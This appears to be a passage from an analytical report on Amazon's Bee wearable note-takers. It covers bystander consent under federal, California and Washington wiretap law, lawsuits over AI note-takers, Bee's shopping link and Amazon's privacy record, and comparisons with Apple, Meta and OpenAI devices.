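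Bee's 2025 plan to capture only the voices of people who had agreed aloud would have answered much of Williams's objection, but GeekWire's summary of Amazon's reply does not mention such a feature. It would be hard to build because the software would have to process everyone's speech long enough to work out who had agreed, and then recognise those people again, probably by storing a pattern of each voice, known as a voiceprint. Illinois requires a company to get written consent before it collects a voiceprint, so the feature could itself create a legal problem.

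A simpler remedy would be for Bee to play a short spoken notice whenever capture began. Everyone nearby would hear it, including people who could not see the light. Amazon has not announced such a feature, and some customers would dislike it because it would make the device conspicuous. Amazon's current safeguards do very little to protect bystanders unless the device's owner is considerate.

### What the record does for its users

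The best argument for accepting some of this intrusion is that some people need the record, including Sutin's correspondents with memory problems and the customers with hearing loss and ADHD whose reviews Bee displays. The customer with ADHD also reports noticing helpful patterns in dealings with other people, and another customer reviews the day's record every evening to make sure nothing was missed. Many people have similar needs that few inexpensive devices meet.

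A strict rule of asking first burdens these users. A person with a poor memory may have to explain a medical condition to every shop assistant and neighbour before using an aid that other people don't need. A patient who cannot remember a doctor's instructions has a strong interest in a written copy, and the doctor has little reason to refuse one. The record can also help someone in a dispute with a business, as Siegler found with his hotel bill.

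Some of these benefits require less intrusion than others. Someone with memory loss needs a lasting record, but someone who is hard of hearing needs to read the words as people say them, and live captions could disappear when the conversation ends. A captions-only setting would therefore serve many deaf users without keeping a permanent record of what bystanders say.

Bee's new plans also weaken the accessibility argument, because new customers must now subscribe to read the exact words or look back more than two weeks.

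### Whose consent the law requires

In the United States, federal law sets minimum protections for private conversations, and states can be stricter. The Wiretap Act lets a person record a conversation if they take part in it or if one participant has agreed beforehand, unless they do so to commit a crime or other legal wrong. This rule is known as one-party consent, and Texas and most other states follow it. California and Amazon's home state, Washington, require everyone's consent.

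| | Federal Wiretap Act | California Penal Code, section 632 | Washington's code, section 9.73.030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | One participant | Every participant | Every participant |
| Speech it protects in person | Speech that the speaker reasonably expects nobody to intercept | "Confidential" communication | "Private" conversation |
| What it prohibits | Acquiring the contents with a device | Eavesdropping or recording with an amplifying or recording device | Intercepting or recording with a device designed to record or transmit |
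| What a victim can claim | Usually $10,000 or more, if the court awards damages | $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual loss if that is higher | Actual loss, or $100 a day up to $1,000 |

All three laws also carry criminal penalties. At California's figure of $5,000, an owner who captured one confidential conversation a week without asking would risk $260,000 in a year (52 × $5,000). Few people sue their friends, though, and a victim would first have to discover that a transcript exists.

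Washington makes consent fairly easy to obtain. One participant only has to announce, in any reasonably effective way, that recording is about to begin, and the recording must include the announcement. A sentence spoken at the start of the conversation would meet this requirement, but a small green light on a wrist probably would not.

### A café table and a telephone call

A Frontier owner might sit in a café with a friend who talks quietly about a medical diagnosis, while two strangers at the next table argue about money.

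In Texas, the owner can capture the conversation with the friend because the owner is part of it. In California, it depends on whether the conversation is confidential. Section 632 excludes situations where people may reasonably expect to be overheard or recorded, and a crowded café is often such a place. But the friend lowered their voice, which suggests they expected nobody else to hear. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the California Supreme Court asked whether a participant reasonably expected that nobody was overhearing or recording. The owner cannot be sure how a judge would apply that test to a quiet conversation at a corner table.

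Washington's courts weigh similar facts, such as the subject, the place and who else was present. An owner in Washington could press the button and then announce that Bee is taking notes. Because Bee keeps no audio, the announcement would be kept only as a line in the transcript. Basic customers cannot open the transcript, so they would find it hardest to show that they had complied.

The strangers' argument is a different case because the owner takes no part in it and neither stranger has agreed to be recorded. One-party consent therefore does not protect the owner, even under federal law. The owner's best defence is that people who argue loudly in a café can expect others to hear them. In California the owner could also argue that the recording was accidental, because section 632 applies only to intentional acts. Both defences would be weaker if the strangers were whispering and Frontier's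 microphones picked up more than a person at the next table could hear.

Apple's latest watch, a rival to the Bee wearables, has a feature called Siri Recap, which takes notes on conversations through the day, and another called Live Rewind, which shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text. Cox (2026), in *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch’s Always Listening AI Features*, reports that the news site 404 Media tested both and captured conversations in a café without the speakers' consent.

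If an Eclipse owner in Texas calls a sister in California, federal and Texas law allow the owner to capture the call without her consent. California law does not, and for calls that involve a mobile phone, section 632.7 of its Penal Code applies even if the conversation is not confidential. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied California's rule to brokers who had recorded calls with Californian clients without telling them, although the brokers were in Georgia, where one party's consent is enough. The owner in Texas should therefore ask for the sister's consent before capturing the call.

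Amazon's reply to its critics is strongest on this point. Eclipse prompts the owner to get permission on every call, so an owner who follows the prompt does not need to know where the other person is or what the law there requires. If the sister agrees, the call is lawful in both states. If her husband then joins on speakerphone, the owner has to ask him too, but Eclipse does not prompt for this.

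### Whether a transcript is a recording

Amazon and Bee emphasise that the software deletes the audio. This probably makes little difference under federal law, because the Wiretap Act defines interception as acquiring the contents of a communication, and contents as information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". Transcripts and summaries both fit that definition. Washington State's law covers devices designed to record or transmit. Bee sends speech through the phone to Amazon's servers, so the law would probably cover it even if Bee kept nothing.

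California's law is more open to argument. It dates from 1967, when a recording device meant something like a tape recorder, so a lawyer could argue that software that discards the sound has not recorded anything. The opposing lawyer could reply that a word-for-word transcript is a record in ordinary English, and that Amazon tells owners to ask permission "each time a recording is started".

Whether processing speech without storing the sound can be unlawful interception is largely untested in court, according to Сизов (2026), *Нові пристрої зі штучним інтелектом можуть наражати користувачів на небезпеку*, a Ukrainian article that draws on CNBC's coverage of the new devices. An owner who treats the missing audio as a defence is taking a risk that they could avoid by asking people for permission.

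Deleting the audio protects bystanders from having their voices played to an audience or used to make a fake, but it also removes the best evidence of what they said. If Bee attributes a remark to the wrong person, as it has in several tests, that person has no recording to prove the mistake.

### Lawsuits over AI note-takers

The most relevant lawsuits so far involve software that joins online meetings. In August 2025 a Californian named Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai, whose note-taking program can join and transcribe video calls. Brewer, who was not an Otter customer, alleged that the program captured a meeting he attended without his consent and that Otter used such conversations to train its software. In *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*, the privacy lawyer Ruehr describes a newer complaint against Granola, another note-taker, which allegedly joined video calls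 without the participants' knowledge. Ruehr advises companies to assess such products as tools for capturing communications, which carry wiretap risks.

Like a bystander near someone wearing a Bee, Brewer was transcribed by software that someone else had chosen. His complaint about consent would apply to Bee almost unchanged, but his complaint about training would be harder to make against Amazon, which says it cannot read Bee's transcripts.

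*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that plaintiffs were still bringing wiretap claims in October 2026, over voice agents and built-in assistants as well as note-takers. Many of these claims rely on California's privacy statute, which sets fixed damages. Plaintiffs have more reason to sue a company than a single user because one case can cover thousands of conversations.

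A company that supplies the software can argue that it only gives the customer a tool, as the maker of a tape recorder does. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a dispute over AI that monitored customer service calls, a federal judge in California let the claims proceed in February 2025. The judge found it enough at that stage to allege that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so. Under that test, Bee's encryption could be very useful to Amazon in court as well as in its advertising. If Amazon really cannot read the conversations, it has a good argument that it is only supplying a tool, though that argument would not protect the owner who made the recording.

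Argento and Kelley, two employment lawyers, warn employers that AI note-taking can break wiretap laws, expose confidential or legally privileged information and make lawsuits more expensive, because detailed transcripts give the other side more to demand. They advise vetting the tools, restricting them by location and setting up consent notices. Employers can do this with meeting software they buy, but they have much less control over a $75 wristband that an employee brings from home, and may have to ban such devices from some rooms.

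No lawsuit over Bee seems to have reached the courts, and the first official scrutiny of listening wearables appears to concern Apple. Cox reported on 7 December 2026 that state attorneys general were looking into the Apple Watch features. AppleInsider's *NH scrutinizing consent issues surrounding always-listening Apple Watch AI feature* (2026) reports that New Hampshire authorities are trying to reconcile the two features with the state's all-party consent law. If they conclude that Apple's text-only notes count as recording, that would be awkward for Amazon too. Bee would still differ from a watch that listens in the background, because pressing its button is a deliberate act. That makes Bee less intrusive, but it also makes it harder for an owner to claim that a capture was accidental.

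### Conversations that lead to shopping

Amazon responds to the shopping objection by saying that the feature is optional. As Bishop reported, it stays off until a subscriber opts in.

Amazon has not said exactly what data passes from Bee to its shop when a customer connects the two. In Amazon's example, someone says they need dish soap. Bee's software processes the transcript in its protected cloud environment and picks out the item. To show dish soap on that customer's Amazon home page, the shop must receive at least the product or category and the account to show it to. It may also receive the date or the reason. Bee's website refers to "insights from your life", which could cover much more than a list of items the owner mentioned.

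Even without any of the transcript, Amazon could learn what a conversation was about from some shopping suggestions, such as prenatal vitamins or a guide to divorce. Many households also share one Amazon account, so a partner who opens the home page may see an item that the device's owner had discussed only with a friend.

Bee promises to keep customers' data from Amazon unless they choose to share it, so the link does not break the promise. But many people would take the promise to mean that Amazon's business would get nothing from their conversations, and the link sends conclusions from those conversations to Amazon's largest consumer business. Those conclusions are then covered by Amazon's general privacy notice, without the protection of Bee's encryption.

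Bee could make the design more private by matching conversations with products inside its protected environment and showing the results only in its own apps. The shop would then receive no information until the owner tapped a suggestion. Amazon shows recommendations in the Bee apps, but it chose to put them on its home page too.

The opt-in also covers only the owner, not the other people talking. Amazon refers to items "you mention", while Bishop describes products that "people mention" in conversation. If a friend says over coffee that she needs a pregnancy test, it is unclear whether Bee would ignore the remark because she is not the owner. Bee has confused speakers before, and if it did so here, her private business would appear on the owner's shopping page.

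Amazon also has a financial reason to treat a passing remark as a need. A reminder to buy soap is useful wherever the owner buys it, but Amazon earns more if the owner buys it from Amazon. When Amazon bought Bee in 2025, TechRadar speculated that getting people to pay to wear a microphone all day might become part of its business model. The feature that arrived 15 months later is narrower than that, and the subscription gives Amazon some income from Bee that does not depend on sales. The opt-in is a reasonable answer for an owner who understands the link and wants it.

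### Amazon's record with Alexa and Ring

The opt-in is reassuring only if Amazon leaves it unchanged, and critics doubt that it will because of the company's history. After news that Amazon employees reviewed Alexa recordings, American and European regulators took notice and some owners unplugged their Echo speakers. Fortune (2019) reports that Apple and Google paused their own review programmes in the backlash, while Amazon added an opt-out and explained in its policies that people might listen to recordings.

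Amazon's two 2023 settlements with the Federal Trade Commission bear more directly on Bee. In the $25 million case over children's Alexa recordings, the government also alleged that Amazon had kept transcripts in some of its databases after parents asked it to delete the recordings. In the $5.8 million Ring case, the commission alleged that one employee had watched thousands of recordings of women in private spaces such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Amazon denied breaking the law in either case.

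Bee's design addresses the Ring case fairly directly, because encryption that shuts out Amazon's staff would stop a curious employee from browsing users' data. It addresses the Alexa case less well, because Amazon allegedly failed to delete transcripts in that case, and Bee keeps transcripts.

Amazon has also changed its products after people bought them. It removed the Echo setting that kept voice recordings out of its cloud. AIhub (2025) noted that owners could still choose how long Amazon saved the recordings, and that people who wanted speech processed at home could switch to a device such as Home Assistant Voice Preview, which does less and takes more technical skill. According to BGR, Amazon later moved all its Prime members to Alexa+ without offering an opt-out. No one has shown that either change broke the law, but both took a choice away from existing customers. Amazon has promised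 not to weaken the protection of data it already holds, but that promise does not prevent it from changing how the shopping link works for future conversations.

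## Bee among Amazon's consumer AI devices

Amazon has spent more than a decade putting Alexa into people's homes, and GeekWire reported in January 2026 that there were more than 600 million Alexa-enabled devices. Most of them are used only at home. An Echo speaker in the kitchen can add milk to a shopping list, but it cannot pick up the many promises its owner makes at work, over lunch or on the train.

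Apple and Google can reach their customers outside the home because they make the software on almost every phone. Amazon tried to do the same in 2014 with the Fire Phone, which sold so badly that the company dropped it a year later. On phones, Alexa is now an app that people have to find and open, while they can usually start Siri or Gemini by pressing a button on the side of the phone.

Bee gets around part of this problem by giving Amazon a microphone outside the home. Frontier has its own microphones and button, so Apple's limits on outside apps do not stop it from capturing speech all day. But Amazon still depends on phones that its competitors control, because the audio travels through the phone and the summaries appear in an app that customers get from Apple's or Google's store.

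### Rausch's "personal mobile devices"

Daniel Rausch, who runs Alexa and Echo, told GeekWire in January 2026 that Amazon would make a big push that year to take Alexa+ further beyond the home. He also hinted at new Amazon "personal mobile devices" that would help customers bring Alexa+ with them through the day.

Amazon was trying to catch up with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which had become everyday tools for millions of people, mostly on phones and computers. In September 2023, Amazon publicly showed Let's Chat, its first attempt at a more conversational Alexa, but never fully released it. Rausch said Amazon had learned from working on it how much effort Alexa+ would need.

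On 8 October 2026, a week before it announced Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse, Amazon introduced three Alexa Tablets, starting at $229. In *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets*, Keith (2026) describes Alexa+ as built into the core of each tablet and promises full access to Google's app store. Panos Panay, the head of Amazon's devices business, had previously built tablets for Microsoft. In *Amazon launches premium Alexa tablets to take on Apple and Samsung*, Herrera (2026) presents the new tablets as premium rivals to those companies' products.

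Neither quite matches Rausch's hint. A tablet has Alexa+, but few people carry one to lunch. People can wear Frontier to lunch, but it has no speaker, and Amazon has not described any way to talk to Alexa through it. Echo Frames, Amazon's glasses, can be worn to lunch and give access to Alexa, but they were already on sale in 2025, so Rausch could hardly have called them new. He may have had another product in mind. The Information reported in September 2025 that Amazon was developing consumer glasses with a built-in display, but the product is unannounced, and such plans often change.

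The rest of Amazon's autumn range was for the home. On 28 October Amazon (2026) announced five Alexa devices "purpose-built for the home", including a bedside clock and a 16-inch smart display. Despite talk of going beyond the home, these were Amazon's largest group of new Alexa products that month.

### How many people use Alexa+, and what it costs

Outlook Business' *Amazon's Alexa+ Rolled Out to 100,000 Users, CEO Andy Jassy Reveals* (2025) reports that Alexa+ had reached 100,000 users in May 2025, two months after the first customers got access. By January 2026 Amazon was counting tens of millions of customers, at least a two-hundredfold increase in eight months. Amazon does not seem to have given a more exact total since.

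This growth is weaker evidence of demand than it looks, because Amazon decided who got Alexa+ and when. It included the assistant in Prime, its membership scheme for fast delivery and video, and later upgraded Prime members automatically, though they could return to the older Alexa by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+". Bee cannot grow this way, because every new user has to buy a device and remember to wear it.

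Figures on what people do with Alexa+ are more informative. Amazon (2026) reported at CES in January that users had twice as many conversations with Alexa+ as with the older Alexa, made three times more purchases and asked for recipes five times more often. Some of the difference may arise because people who sign up early for a new assistant tend to use it a lot. Rausch also told GeekWire that 76% of what customers did with Alexa+ was "not possible with any other AI", and gave controlling devices and managing family logistics as examples. That count is generous, because Google's and Apple's assistants can also control devices such as lights.

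Alexa+ is free with Prime. *Amazon Debuts Alexa+ Generative AI* (2025) reports that when Amazon announced the assistant in February 2025, it planned to charge everyone else $19.99 a month. Prime cost $14.99 a month in the United States at the time, so almost nobody had a reason to buy Alexa+ separately. PPC Land describes the free and unlimited access as an incentive to join Prime. In its November 2026 overview of Alexa+, Amazon also offers the assistant free on compatible Fire TV devices, but gives no price for people who have neither Prime nor one of those devices.

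### How the devices fit together

At CES, Amazon used the term "ambient AI" for Ring cameras and Alexa+ as well as Bee, describing them as products that are there when customers need them and "disappear into the background" when they don't. In practice, each product covers a different place.

Amazon's Echo speakers and displays are designed for use at home. In December 2025, Panay said Alexa+ on these devices can confirm whether anyone has fed the dogs and remember which restaurants each family member suggested and which ones the others vetoed (Fortune, 2025). He compared it to a butler, a personal shopper and a home manager. The new Echo Studio speaker has a camera, which Amazon says lets Alexa+ "see and help".

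Fire TV puts Alexa+ on the television, where it mostly helps people find something to watch. Ring covers the front door and the area around the house. Its newest features include Fire Watch, which uses cameras to look for smoke and flames during wildfires, and a store for other companies' apps that work with Ring cameras.

Some other companies' products use Alexa+. GeekWire lists Sonos and Bose speakers, LG and Samsung televisions, and BMW cars. BMW's assistant is based on Alexa+, which makes the car one of the few places outside the home where Amazon's assistant is built in. Customers can also use Alexa+ in a web browser, where they can upload documents for it to read.

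In January 2026 Amazon also announced that the health-tracking company Oura was beginning to offer a link to Alexa+ so that its customers could ask about their health data. Amazon's own wearable did not connect to Alexa+ until nine months later.

A Bee belongs to one person and covers that person's conversations wherever they take place, while an Echo serves a household. A family's Echo may have a record that the dogs have eaten, but only Bee would have a record that one member of the family promised a colleague a contract by Friday.

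### From silence in January to a link in October

Amazon declined in January to discuss connecting Bee with Alexa, possibly just to keep an unfinished feature quiet. The link also raised a problem that Oura's did not, because Alexa, an Amazon service, would have to read out parts of records that Bee had just begun encrypting so that Amazon could not read them.

In October Amazon left that choice to the owner, who has to connect the two services before Alexa can fetch anything from Bee.

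This link is useful but narrow. Amazon describes it as working in one direction, from Bee to Alexa. If the owner tells an Echo to remember a dentist's appointment, it is unclear whether the appointment ever reaches Bee. Amazon also describes people asking Alexa for Bee's notes, but doesn't describe Alexa raising them unprompted. Panay argued that an assistant could complete tasks better if it knew about a customer's whole day, and reading out a list on request falls short of that. A fuller version might notice on Thursday night that the contract still hadn't gone out and remind the owner without being asked.

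The link could also expose a user's private records to other people in the home. If a kitchen speaker can read out one person's meeting summary, a teenager or a guest might be able to ask for it too. Echo devices can already tell voices apart when customers set this up, but Amazon has not made clear whether Alexa checks who is speaking before it opens Bee's notes.

The connection is limited to the United States for now, because Amazon sells Bee only there. Alexa+ has already reached Canada, and Amazon is promoting a Japanese version.

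### How Bee could earn money

Amazon has confirmed two sources of revenue for Bee, device sales and Bee Pro subscriptions. It has not published sales figures for either or said whether Bee is profitable. At $99 a year, 100,000 subscribers would bring in $9.9 million, which would probably pay for a small team but would be a negligible part of Amazon's revenue.

Bee's combination of a cheap device and a monthly fee is common among makers of AI wearables. In July 2025 Michelson (2025), in *With Bee Acquisition, Amazon Makes a Big Play in AI Wearables*, found that about half of them used it, usually charging $10 to $20 a month. The others charged more for the device and nothing afterwards. The monthly fee is a change of approach for Amazon, which has long sold Echo speakers cheaply in the hope that their owners would buy other things from it later.

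Shopping could become a third source. Amazon has confirmed the feature but has not said how much it expects to earn from it. A rough calculation suggests that the subscription matters more. Amazon commonly takes about 15% of the price when another company sells something through its shop. To bring in as much as a year of Bee Pro, one customer would have to make this much in extra purchases:

$99 ÷ 0.15 = $660 a year, or $55 a month

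That is eleven $5 bottles of dish soap every month, counting only purchases the customer would not otherwise have made on Amazon. Some people might spend that much if Bee also noticed when they needed a birthday present or had a broken vacuum cleaner. But most people already buy their soap somewhere, many of them from Amazon.

Amazon offers the suggestions only to subscribers, which also suggests that it did not design Bee mainly to sell more goods. If it had, it would have had a strong reason to offer them to people on the free plan too. It may still do so once it has seen how subscribers react.

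Amazon also has a much bigger AI shopping product. Alexa for Shopping, an assistant in Amazon's app and on its website, replaced Rufus in May 2026. Retail Dive (2026) reports that more than 350 million shoppers had used it over the previous twelve months, a figure that must include many Rufus users. Chief executive Andy Jassy said American customers who used the assistant spent 40% more per order than those who didn't.

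That 40% does not show that the assistant makes people spend more, because people are more likely to ask for advice when choosing a laptop than when reordering toothpaste, and laptops cost more. The figure is an even poorer guide to Bee, whose suggestions start from a remark in conversation rather than a question about what to buy.

A fourth possibility is that Bee makes customers more loyal to Alexa+, and through it to Prime. According to Retail Dive, Jassy said that shoppers who try Alexa+ join Prime at nearly 25% higher rates. People already interested in Prime may also be more likely to try Alexa+, so the assistant did not necessarily cause the difference. Amazon has not said that it expects Bee to have a similar effect.

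Bee's prices suggest that loyalty is not yet Amazon's main aim. A Prime member gets Alexa+ at no extra charge but has to pay for Bee Pro before Alexa will read out Bee's notes. Levytam (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse AI Devices Starting at $74.99*, noted this separate subscription on launch day. If Amazon mainly wanted Bee to make Alexa+ more attractive, it could include Bee Pro in Prime, as it did with Alexa+. For now, Amazon seems to expect Bee to cover at least some of its own costs.

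Bee Pro subscribers have more to lose by cancelling the longer they stay, though. After two years, a subscriber may have archived hundreds of conversations, and switching to the free plan would let them see only the last 14 days. Owners can export their records with Bee's command-line tool, but few people who buy a $75 wristband are likely to use one.

When Amazon bought Bee, Michelson imagined that the company could also earn money by playing advertisements in the customer's ear. For example, a shopper at the fish counter of Whole Foods, which Amazon owns, would hear a discount code for grouper and get a bigger discount for listening to an advertisement. Michelson also suggested that conversations passing through Amazon's cloud could give the company an advantage in training data. Amazon has announced neither. Bee has no earpiece, and its encryption is supposed to keep Amazon from reading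 the conversations.

### What competing devices sense, and how they answer

Amazon's competitors have made different choices about what a device should sense, whether it should answer, and how customers should pay. The table is current as of early December 2026, except where it lists another date.

| Device | Senses | Responds with | Payment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee Frontier | Sound | Text in an app, or speech through Alexa+ | $74.99, plus $11.99 a month for Bee Pro | On sale in the United States |
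| Plaud NotePin S | Sound | Text in an app | Device plus a monthly fee | On sale |
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | Sound and images | Speech | $300 to $400 in July 2025 | On sale |
| Meta Muse Charm | Sound and images | Speech and a small screen | $299, including a year of mobile service | Launched on 3 December |
| Limitless pendant | Sound | Text in an app | $99 before the sale to Meta | Meta bought the company |
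| Apple Watch with Siri Recap | Sound | Text on a screen, and speech from Siri | Price of the watch | Journalists have tested it |
| OpenAI's device | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Unreleased in late October |

Plaud is Bee's nearest rival. Its recorders also turn conversations into notes, but they keep the audio, so an owner who doubts a summary can play it back. Keeping the audio also makes the privacy problem worse. In July 2025, Michelson grouped Plaud with makers that charged under $100 for a device and $10 to $20 a month, although this was a broad grouping, not a list of exact prices. Plaud has no shop, speaker or television to connect its notes to. That matters only if Bee's owners come to value these connections, and Eadicicco found the two devices equally helpful at networking events without any such links.

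Meta has sold far more AI wearables than Bee. Michelson reports that by July 2025 it had sold more than two million pairs of Ray-Ban glasses, and that they made up 60% of purchases in some Ray-Ban stores. People were already willing to wear Ray-Bans, whereas Bee has to persuade them to wear something new. Unlike Bee, the glasses can also read and translate a menu, or answer a question aloud while the wearer's hands are full.

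Some people object to the camera, and Siegler wrote in October 2026 that Meta was already facing a public backlash against the glasses. Meta now also lists a model called Ray-Ban Meta Audio, which apparently has no camera and would therefore be closer to Bee's audio-only design. Leaving out the camera will not satisfy everyone, since many objections to Bee concern the microphone.

### Muse Charm and OpenAI's device

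Meta's newest product, Muse Charm, competes with Bee more directly. It is a pocket-sized device for Muse, Meta's AI agent. Orders opened on 1 December 2026, two days before its launch, according to a MacRumors report quoted in Tsai's *Muse Charm* (2026). The owner presses a button on the side to ask a question or request a task. It can take notes in meetings, as Bee can, but unlike Bee it can work without a phone because it has its own 5G connection. Gizchina's *Meta Muse Charm Is Here* (2026) describes a two-inch touchscreen and two cameras.

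All this equipment uses a lot of power. Meta advertises up to 24 hours on a charge, compared with Frontier's seven days. The difference is consistent with Sutin's reasons for leaving a camera out of Bee. Charging every night may be acceptable to someone who wants to ask for things, but a device that is supposed to listen in the background misses every evening it spends on the charger.

Meta has also made Muse more of an agent. In Meta's examples, Muse tracks prices, does research while its owner is at lunch, and offers to book a cheaper flight to Rome. Like Amazon's assistant, it helps its owner shop. But Muse mostly works from requests, while Bee can base suggestions on a remark its owner makes to a friend.

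The two devices are closer in cost than their prices suggest. A Frontier with two years of Bee Pro on the annual plan costs $272.99, $26 less than a Muse Charm. The Charm's owner will presumably have to pay for mobile service after the first year, so Bee should be cheaper over two years. It is much cheaper for someone who only wants to try such a device and is satisfied with Bee Basic.

Meta had already bought Limitless, whose pendant did almost the same job as Bee. Siegler considered the pendant perhaps the most promising of the earlier devices and guessed that this was why Meta bought the company. It is unclear how much of Limitless's work went into Muse Charm, though its meeting notes are an obvious candidate.

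OpenAI's device remains the hardest to compare. In late October 2026, Siegler still described the product, which OpenAI is developing with Jony Ive, as forthcoming. He expected it, like Muse Charm, to carry out tasks as well as listen. OpenAI would have an advantage over Amazon because millions of people already use ChatGPT every day and might want a device that works with it. But it would share Amazon's difficulty of not making its customers' phones.

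### Why Apple may be the hardest competitor

Unlike Amazon, Apple does not have to sell its customers a separate gadget for note-taking, because many of them already wear an Apple Watch and charge it every night. The watch's note-taking feature, Siri Recap, had not yet arrived when Siegler compared it with Bee in October, but journalists had tried it by early December.

Apple's limits on outside apps helped push Bee's founders from the Apple Watch to their own wristband. Apple can exempt its own apps from those limits, which is awkward for Amazon. A Bee owner with an Apple Watch may soon be wearing two devices that do similar work.

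Bee still has some advantages. It costs far less than an Apple Watch, runs for a week on a charge and now appears to work with Android phones, which the Apple Watch does not. It also starts listening only when its owner presses the button, which may help if the public objects to watches that listen in the background. Siegler was unsure whether every large technology company would rush to copy Bee or a backlash would get such devices "banned everywhere". Apple and Meta have since brought out products that take notes on conversations, so the first prediction is at least partly coming true. If a backlash also leads to bans, Bee's button and lack of a camera may not be enough to exempt it.
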